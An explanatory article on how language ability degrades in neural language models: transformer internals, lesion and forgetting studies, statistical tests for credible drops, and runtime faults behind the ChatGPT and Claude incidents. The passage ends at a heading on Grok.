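# Damage to language ability in neural networks: how it arises, how it spreads and how developers diagnose it

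## How a language model produces text, and where damage can enter

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", and unlikely to be "refrigerator". Software can produce text of any length by repeatedly running the model, picking a word and appending it to the text.

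The network's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. A small model has about a billion of them, and a large one has many times more. Language damage is an unintended change that makes the model's language worse. The change can be to the weights, to the intermediate results that the network computes with them, or to the step that picks the next word. Its effect can be as slight as a verb that disagrees with its subject, or as severe as one word repeated until the software cuts off the reply. Developers encounter damage after compressing a model, training it on new material or moving it to different servers, and any of these can produce the same bad sentence. To tell the causes apart, developers need some knowledge of how the model turns its input into the next word.

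### One sentence through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. The example used here is the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) worked out much of how pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers, processes such sentences. The sizes below are for that model.

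Software first cuts the text into tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This fragment has five, one for each word. Each token has a row of 2,048 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. Every layer then produces an updated vector for every token, so "cabinet" has 17 hidden states in all. The first depends only on the word "cabinet". The model has to produce a verb from the last, which must therefore contain the information that "keys", three positions back, is plural.

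Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one position to another. Each layer of pythia-1b has eight attention heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the hidden state at the current position into a shorter vector of 256 numbers, called the query. The key matrix turns the hidden states at the current position and every earlier one into vectors of the same length, called keys. The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query with that position's key and dividing it by 16, the square root of 256. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of attention that add up to one. If the scores for the five words were 0,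 3, 0, 0 and 1, the word "keys" would get 78% of the attention.

To compute what it passes on, the head uses its value matrix to turn each hidden state into another vector of 256 numbers. It averages these vectors according to the shares, and its output matrix converts the average back into 2,048 numbers. A fault in the query or key matrix therefore makes the head draw on the wrong words, while a fault in the value or output matrix corrupts the information the head passes on. Information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state of "keys" cannot draw on "cabinet", which comes later.

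The rest of a layer is the feed-forward layer, which treats each position alone. In pythia-1b it has two matrices. One expands the hidden state to 8,192 values, a simple function suppresses most of the negative ones, and the other matrix converts the result back to 2,048. Researchers call each of the 8,192 values a neuron. Many newer open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), use a gated design with three matrices, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). For a hidden state x, the variant that *Prox* (2026) gives as the most widely adopted computes

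FFN(x) = (xU ⊙ SiLU(xG)) D

Here U, G and D are the up, gate and down matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the up matrix gives −2 for a neuron and the gate matrix gives 4, the neuron's value is about −7.9. If the gate matrix gives −4 instead, the value is about 0.14, so the neuron is nearly off. The down matrix then converts all the neuron values back into a vector the size of the hidden state.

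Attention and the feed-forward layer each add to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. When researchers say that components "read" from the stream and "write" to it, they mean a matrix multiplication and an addition. The stream does no computing itself, but it is the only channel between components, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Because everything written to the stream adds up, any component's output can influence every later component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes.

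Whatever a layer adds to the sum, including errors, stays there until a later layer cancels it. An error that enters at the word "keys" in one layer is therefore part of the input to all the layers above. It can reach "cabinet" only through an attention head, because nothing else connects the two positions.

A normalisation step before each attention and feed-forward layer rescales the hidden state to keep the overall size of its numbers steady. The older form subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, while a newer one, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Learned factors then scale the individual entries. Because the divisor is calculated from all the entries, a fault in one can change the rest. Suppose that all 2,048 entries have size 1 and a fault turns one of them into 1,000. The root mean square rises to about 22, so the division shrinks every healthy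 entry to about a twenty-second of its former size.

In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues traced the plural from "keys" to the verb through a small number of parts. Ten neurons at the position of the subject amplify its grammatical number, a single attention head in layer 13 carries it to the last position, and eight neurons in the final two layers influence which verb form the model produces. Replacing the activations of these parts (the values they compute for a given input) with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in activations from the matching sentence with "key" had 83% of the effect of changing the noun itself. The researchers do not consider this the whole mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a similar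 arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B, where one head writes the subject's number into the residual stream and a neuron reads it. Positive values of that neuron promote "are" and "were", and negative values promote "is" and "has".

### From the last hidden state to the next token

The final step, the readout, turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model normalises the hidden state at "cabinet", the last position, one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The readout uses only the hidden state at the last position, so information about "keys" can affect the verb only if it has already reached that position.

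For sentences of this kind, Yao and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.48 between the log probabilities of the right and the wrong verb in the fully trained pythia-1b, or odds of about 32 to 1. The software that runs the model can then take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, an option *Failure by Interference* (2025) also mentions. At odds of 32 to 1, a random draw between the two verbs would still produce the wrong verb, "is", about 3 times in 100. A single grammatical error is therefore not evidence of damage, and anyone who suspects damage needs to know how often the healthy model made such errors.

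The software adds the chosen token to the input, and the model predicts the next one from the longer text. It works this way because the model was trained only to predict the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Because each prediction depends on the earlier tokens, a mistake affects the predictions that follow. If the software has picked "is", the model has to continue from "The keys to the cabinet is". Its attention heads can still draw on the hidden states at "cabinet", which hold traces of the plural and of the preference for "are", but ordinary generation does not go back and replace a token already chosen. A fault that affects only token selection can therefore spoil the rest of a reply, even though all the weights are undamaged.

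### Perplexity

The most common measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model predicted as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens.

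If the last probability drops from 1/4 to 1/1024 and the others stay the same, perplexity rises to 16. It would also be 16 if the model had become mildly worse everywhere and gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/16. A model that has lost one construction can therefore have the same perplexity as one that has become vaguer about everything, so we can tell from a rise in perplexity that something is wrong, but not what. Perplexity also can't reveal a fault in how the software picks tokens, because it is calculated on existing text, where the software picks none.

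### Formal and functional competence

"Worse language" can mean two different things, and the usual terms for them come from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which words are possible, how they inflect and how they combine into sentences. "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" fails on formal competence. Functional competence is the use of language to reason, recall facts, keep track of a situation and achieve things with other people. "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." is grammatical but fails on functional competence, because the second sentence refers to a dog that the first has ruled out.

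The distinction comes from studies of people. Patients with global aphasia have lost nearly all language, but some can still play chess and do arithmetic. Brain imaging also suggests that a network of regions responds to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or computer code. A language model may not have a similarly separate part that handles language.

The design of a standard transformer includes no separate part for language. All its layers have the same structure, the same matrices process a line of poetry and a line of algebra, and training rewards only the prediction of the next token. Some division of labour may still form during training. Mahowald and colleagues call this emergent modularity, as opposed to architectural modularity, which engineers build in. Whether it has formed in a particular model has to be tested by experiment. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms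 dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the smallest set of connections that suffices for each of ten tasks, and the results were mixed. The sets for formal tasks had little in common with those for functional tasks, but they also had little in common with one another. However, the formal sets performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. Someone diagnosing a damaged model therefore cannot assume that it has a language centre to inspect, or that a loss of grammar will leave reasoning intact.

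### Lesions, and three ways in for damage

The usual experiment for such questions is the lesion, also called ablation: a researcher deliberately removes or overwrites weights or activations to see what the model can no longer do. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) picked one of the seven matrices described above (query, key, value, output, gate, up or down) in one layer and set a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its weights to zero. Hanna and colleagues point out that activations and weights are seldom zero in normal operation, so a model may fail after a zero lesion because later layers receive input unlike anything from training, even if the missing part didn't do the job being tested. Overwriting with an average value, as Yao and colleagues did, disrupts later layers less, and swapping in the activation from a different sentence disrupts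 them less still.

Unlike a lesion, damage proper is unintentional. One way it can arise is when weights are removed or overwritten, because a developer compresses a model too aggressively or a copying error corrupts a file. The lesions made by Roll and colleagues give an idea of the effect. When the researchers damaged the gate matrix, models of about a billion weights often produced only punctuation or repeated the same few function words.

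Further training can also cause damage, because it changes weights that earlier abilities depend on. If a company trains a multilingual model further on English contracts alone, for example, the model's Spanish may get worse, which is a case of forgetting. But changes to the weights are not harmful in themselves. Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number at an early checkpoint of pythia-1b, while one head in layer 13 mainly carried it at the final checkpoint. The model got 99.0% of the test pairs right at the early checkpoint and still got 94.8% right at the final one. A changed mechanism is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show by itself that the model is damaged.

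Finally, the model may be intact while the software or hardware that runs it makes errors. In August 2025 a misconfigured server caused Claude, Anthropic's model, to put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Running the same weights on a correctly configured server would have prevented these errors, which it could not do if the weights themselves were damaged.

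## Measuring which language abilities have dropped

A developer finds out which abilities a model has lost by comparing it with a version known to be good, usually the checkpoint saved before the last change. The developer tests both versions with the same items, prompts and decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each token. A low score for the suspect model alone doesn't show that it has lost an ability, because some models are already weak in a particular language when they are released.

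A change in decoding settings can look like damage. One such setting is temperature, the number the software divides the logits by before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, Pythia-1b's odds for the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" are 32 to 1. At 0.6 they rise to about 320 to 1, so a random draw picks the wrong verb about 3 times in 1,000 instead of 3 in 100. A developer who tests the old version at 0.6 and the new one at 1 would therefore find about ten times as many of these errors in the new version, even if the weights were identical.

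Identical prompts can still put one version at a disadvantage. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained further on computer code. When the prompts used a chat format without examples, the code models seemed to have forgotten a lot, mainly because they often answered in code, where the scoring software couldn't find the answer. The apparent loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few solved questions to show the expected format. A developer who finds a drop should therefore repeat the test with a second prompt format and read some of the failed answers.

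### Perplexity and minimal pairs

Perplexity is easy to measure because the model only has to process existing text and nobody has to mark its answers. Developers should calculate it separately for each language and each kind of text. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a test set are English and 5% are Spanish, and the perplexity is 10 on both. If only the Spanish perplexity doubles, to 20, the perplexity of the whole set rises to just 10.4 or so, which is easy to dismiss. The two versions of the model being compared must also split text into the same tokens, because perplexity is an average per token.

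Minimal pairs show more precisely what has gone wrong. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, of which only one is acceptable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, which would happen half the time by chance.

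The standard English collection is *BLiMP* (2019), which has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples each, grouped into 12 categories such as agreement and argument structure. Linguists wrote templates, software filled them with words, and crowd workers checked the results. Developers need to look at each of the 67 scores. If a model's accuracy on one type drops from 95% to 55%, the model has almost lost that rule, but its average over all types falls by only 0.6 points.

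The templates also limit what the test covers. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for varying little in structure and having implausible meanings. The sentences average fewer than ten tokens, so a model that loses track of the subject only in long sentences could still pass. Developers need other collections for other languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes CLiMP, with 16,000 Chinese pairs, and DistilLingEval, with 82,711 German examples covering eight phenomena.

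A severely damaged model can still score perfectly on minimal pairs, because the test only compares the probabilities of two sentences. If a fault makes both sentences a thousand times less probable, the score stays the same. The lost probability goes to other text, possibly nonsense, which the model would then tend to generate.

### Generated text and answers in the wrong language

Developers therefore also have to have both versions generate text. Some failures are easy to count automatically, such as replies that repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. For instance, when Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of two related models, the result often looped over words or phrases and never gave a final answer. Subtler errors need a reader or a scoring scheme such as the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts tests for people with aphasia. Generated text can also fail to reveal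 damage, since a model can avoid a construction it has lost, and nobody will notice unless a prompt calls for it.

Instruction-following tests such as IFEval check whether a reply meets explicit constraints, for example on punctuation or letter case. A model can fail these tests even when its grammar is intact, and such failures also lower its scores on tests of other abilities. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code reasoning answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers, so the scoring software could mark a correct answer wrong.

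A multilingual model can also write fluent sentences in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark for this error. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) describes the benchmark as covering 15 languages and using two measures. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the language the user wanted. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing answers that contain no stray English words. If 80 of 100 answers meant to be in Japanese pass the line-level test and 4 of those 80 contain a stray English word, the line-level rate is 80% and the word-level rate is 95%.

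Healthy models differ widely on this test. When the prompt and the expected answer were in the same language, Marchisio and colleagues measured an average line-level rate of 56.2% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 Instruct and 99.7% for Llama 3.1. A score of 90% would therefore be a reason to suspect damage in a copy of Llama 3.1, even though Llama 3 often answers in the wrong language when it is undamaged. The smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, switches mostly into English, according to *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025).

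Both rates depend on software that identifies the language of each line, and short lines give it little text to work with. The rates can also miss small intrusions, such as the Thai or Chinese characters that a faulty server put into Claude's English replies. A line with one stray character is still mostly English, so it could pass the line test. The word test would miss the character because it looks only for English words in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. To detect these errors, a developer would have to count characters from unexpected scripts.

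### Counting items lost and gained

A model's average score can stay the same even when its answers to individual items change. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, although the two cancel out in an average. They therefore compared the results item by item, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as what they call backward transfer. Below, these items are called "lost" and "gained".

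Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after further training, but it now misses 80 that it used to get right and gets 80 right that it used to miss. Comparing only the overall accuracy would not reveal that 16% of the results changed. Some of these changes will be due to luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may guess right one time and wrong the next.

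To correct for this, the researchers assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the *k* options. With four options, one guess in four is right, so there should be one lucky answer for every three wrong ones. The 300 wrong answers in the example imply 100 lucky ones, which leaves 600 that the model knew. If A is accuracy, the share of items that the researchers expect a model to lose by chance is

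F_chance = (1 − A_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − A_after)

The first factor is the share of lucky answers before training, here 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. The second is the share of wrong answers afterwards, 0.3. Their product is 0.03, or 30 items, so 50 of the 80 losses remain after the correction. The same calculation leaves 50 of the 80 gains. With only two options per question, the product would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 90 items. That is more than the 80 observed, and the researchers set negative results to zero, so no losses or gains would remain.

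The formula probably subtracts too little, because it applies the overall error rate of 30% to the lucky answers, as if the model were as likely to know those items after training as any others. Suppose training changed nothing, and the model guesses again on the 400 four-option items it didn't know before. It would now miss about 75 of the 100 items it first guessed correctly, and get about 75 of the other 300 right. These would count as 75 losses and 75 gains, so guessing could account for nearly all of the 80 losses in the example.

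Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter one, which counts an item only if the model gives the same result with two different random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). If a model guessed afresh at 400 items, only about 14 would count as losses under the stricter measure. The two measures correlated strongly across the tests, so the differences between models and subjects are probably real, but the percentages may be too high.

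### Losses by type of further training

The researchers calculated the corrected counts for nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model and a further-trained version of it, on about 100 tests. They call a loss below 10% of items low, one between 10% and 20% moderate, and anything above that high. The table shows some of the results from Harmon and colleagues as percentages of items, corrected for guessing. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

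| Further training | Resulting model | Lost, all items | Gained, all items | Lost, language items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1 Distill Qwen, 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
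| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3, 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 20.9 |

Most of the losses were low or moderate, less than the researchers had expected from the literature on catastrophic forgetting. Item counts matter because gains can hide losses in an average. The code model lost 7.6% of items and gained 6.2%, so its average accuracy barely changed. Instruction tuning and reasoning training of base models brought larger gains, especially in mathematics, but also pronounced losses on tests of culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to lose less. The s1.1 series, which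 had reasoning training on a small dataset, lost 7.7% of items at 7 billion weights and 3.9% at 32 billion.

With large datasets the results varied widely, and the range of topics in the training data seems to explain part of this. Models trained only on mathematics or code lost more than models trained on a mixture. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model itself produces. *Retaining by Doing*, however, reports that reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models. This result deserves more weight because the study was designed to compare the two methods, whereas Harmon and colleagues grouped existing models that also differed in their starting points and data.

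The last column is a limited measure of language ability, because its items are multiple-choice questions about things like sarcasm, ambiguous pronouns and adjective order, and they don't test whether the model can write. Some of the losses come from the format of the answers. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct often didn't follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, and its losses shrank when the researchers used a second language model to find the answers in its output. Base models got solved examples in their prompts while instruction-tuned models didn't, so comparisons between the two reflect a change in prompt as well as in weights. The researchers caution that a model may still have the knowledge behind a lost item but no longer produce it when asked. Developers can test this by checking how quickly fine-tuning restores the correct answer.

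### Changes that accuracy does not show

Accuracy, even when measured item by item, covers only part of what users notice. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly in *CapTrack*, as any systematic drift that makes a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability worse. Their main example is a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion weights that they trained further on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on following instructions. Those two results would not have revealed that its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

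CapTrack sorts behaviour into three groups:

- **CAN** is what a model can do with an ideal prompt. It covers knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, faithfulness to sources, and robustness to rephrased prompts, unfamiliar domains and other languages.
- **WILL** is what a model does by default: whether it answers at all, how much it covers, and how long and how formatted its answers are.
- **HOW** is how reliably a model carries out a task, including following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools, remembering earlier turns, handling long inputs and citing sources.

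The suite draws on 30 existing benchmarks and has about 14,500 items. Another language model judges the answers that no simple rule can score.

Thede and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on mixtures of general data with either legal or medical data. They used instruction fine-tuning on 60,000 example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 126,000 examples, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They ran every evaluation with three seeds.

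Instruction fine-tuning caused the most drift. The table gives the average changes after fine-tuning on the legal mixture, as percentages of each model's original score. A fall of 13.5%, for example, would lower a score of 80 to about 69.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
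| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Of the capability tests, those in other languages showed the worst losses, up to 29.4% for Llama after fine-tuning and about 9% after DPO alone. Gemma was largely unaffected. The Qwen models also scored lower in other languages while their knowledge and reasoning stayed stable, which suggests that the languages were the problem. This comparison matters because the multilingual tests measure accuracy partly on mathematics problems, so worse mathematics could also lower the scores. DPO after fine-tuning reversed some of the drift, and Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

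Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models. The two studies used different training data and measured different things, so a model's size alone doesn't justify skipping the tests.

Not every change in these tables is damage. A model that gives shorter answers with fewer bullet points may be doing what its developer trained it to do, and the researchers stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the application. The results on other languages and on following instructions are better evidence of language damage than the results on style.

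### When a drop is credible

A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so its result has a margin of error. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or about 1.4 percentage points. Suppose the new version scores 66%. If the two versions had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and the 4-point drop would be slightly less than two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

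Using the same items for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the items whose result changed are evidence of a difference. If 100 items went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the net loss is 40 items, with a standard error of roughly the square root of 100 + 60, or 12.6 items. The same drop of 4 points is now more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, is based on this reasoning.

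Random token selection also adds noise. The simplest way to measure it is to run the known good version twice with different seeds and count the items it answers correctly in the first run but loses in the second. If it loses 75 of 1,000 this way, then 80 losses in the suspect model are no reason to suspect damage. This check is safer than a formula because it requires no assumption about how models guess. Always taking the most probable token removes most of this noise, but then the test doesn't measure the errors users would see with random selection.

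Results for small groups of items are especially noisy. Harmon and colleagues found that OpenThinker3 lost 8.4% of items overall, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. In the culture group, which has only two tests, it lost 16.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The earlier OpenThinker model lost 13.3% in that group, but the variation is too large to tell which model did worse.

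Looking at many scores also produces false alarms. If a developer checks all 67 types of pair in *BLiMP* and flags every change that chance would produce 5% of the time, about three types will look different even when the model is unchanged. *BLiMP* uses 1,000 pairs per type on the assumption that this keeps random noise small, but pairs built from one template resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated sentences would.

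A drop is credible when it is clearly larger than the difference between two runs of the good version and recurs with new seeds and a second prompt format. It should also appear on new items that test the same ability in another way. For instance, if a model seems to have lost subject-verb agreement, the sentences it writes should contain more agreement errors than before. If they don't, the developer should first check the test and the scoring software.

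## Ruling out faults in the software and hardware

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to produce nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to the step that picks tokens, not to the model's weights. An optimisation had introduced a bug, and inference kernels (small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors, or GPUs) gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations. The software therefore picked slightly wrong token numbers. Tokens with neighbouring numbers can be unrelated words, so these small errors turned sentences into nonsense. ChatGPT was back to normal less than eight hours after OpenAI said it was investigating.

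Retraining a model does not repair faults in its runtime, the software and hardware that run it. When a drop in language ability is credible, the developer should therefore check the runtime before looking for damage in the weights.

### Checking from the output back to the weights

The developer starts by running the original weights on a reference implementation, a simple and usually slow program whose results are known to be correct. If the prompts that produced bad text still do so there, the weights are the most likely cause. Otherwise, the production runtime is probably at fault. Many faults are intermittent, so the developer needs to run many prompts and compare error rates.

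Comparing the replies word for word doesn't work, because even two healthy servers can produce different ones. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order therefore get slightly different logits. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the software picks. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that one different token can make the rest of the text diverge.

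Comparing token probabilities avoids this problem. The developer gives both implementations the same finished text and records the probability each assigns to every next token. Because both process identical input, a small difference at one position can't change the words at the next. According to *IMMACULATE*, differences caused only by rounding should have a stable and predictable distribution, while aggressive quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) or a substituted model causes clearly larger differences. The developer can measure the normal differences between healthy servers and use them as the tolerance.

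If the probabilities differ by more than that, comparing hidden states layer by layer will show where the difference begins. *MemVanta* (2026) lists mismatched tokenizers, quantisation bugs, and mistakes in normalisation or position encoding (which represents word order) as possible causes. A mismatched tokenizer, for instance, changes the input before the first layer, while an error in the rotary position encoding used in many current models first affects the queries and keys.

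Even when the probabilities match, the runtime may still be at fault, because the software picks each token after the model has calculated the probabilities. Suppose a bug discards "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model still gives "are" 32 times the probability of "is", but the software has to pick something else. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for such errors, which compares the tokens a server generated with the predictions of a trusted implementation that uses the same random seed. Fixing the seed leaves very few valid choices, so a wrong one is easy to detect. The test detected sampling errors and simulated bugs. It also distinguished the output of a model quantised to 4 bits from normal output almost perfectly, using at most 300 tokens.

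The developer then repeats these comparisons on every hardware platform and every server pool (a group of servers with the same configuration). An average over all servers can hide a serious fault in one pool. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a faulty pool where accuracy is 35% instead of 70%. Overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points, far below the standard error of 1.4 points for a test with 1,000 items. Sending the same 1,000 items only to that pool would reveal a drop of about 35 points.

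A server that fails this test may be computing incorrectly, or its copy of the weights may be corrupt. The developer can find out which by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the bytes of a file, and almost any change to the file changes it. The developer should calculate it from the weights in the server's memory, because a correct file can become corrupt during loading. Some servers also quantise or rearrange weights when they load them, so the developer should compare the checksum with one from a healthy server of the same configuration. If the checksums differ, reloading the weights may be enough to fix the server. If they match, the weights are intact and the server is computing incorrectly.

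### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Between August and early September 2025, three faults overlapped.

| Fault | Step that failed | Models affected | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing, before the model processed the prompt | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
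| Unexpected characters | Token generation, where some tokens got far too much probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Finding the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short prompts. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming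 tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

The second fault began with a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. This put Thai and Chinese characters in English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should catch a Thai greeting in an English reply but can't catch a misplaced bracket in a program, because brackets are expected there.

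When Claude generates text, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one at random. The compiler fault dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.

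The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to speed them up. For example, the probabilities 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004 in bfloat16 but remain distinct in 32 bits. Operations at different precisions could therefore pick different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection.

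In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the top tokens. This method was supposed to make errors only among the least probable of them, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It then switched to an exact method and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

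Several things delayed the diagnosis. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token mid-calculation may spoil a sentence without changing the final answer, so a benchmark that scores only the answer will miss it. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they had few bad replies to study. Each fault also had different symptoms and rates on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

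Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the faults came to light gradually. The entry of 9 September lists two faults, an update on 12 September adds Opus 3 to the affected models, and a full report on all three faults followed on 17 September. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also announced that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where test prompts can be misrouted just as users' requests can.

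Outside engineers questioned whether better evaluations were the right remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known result. A unit test could check that the selection code always keeps the most probable token, and a single failure would reveal a bug that might take thousands of benchmark questions to notice. But because this bug depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, the selection code could have passed when tested alone. The test would have to run within the full production program, at the batch sizes that real traffic creates.

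### Grok's word salad

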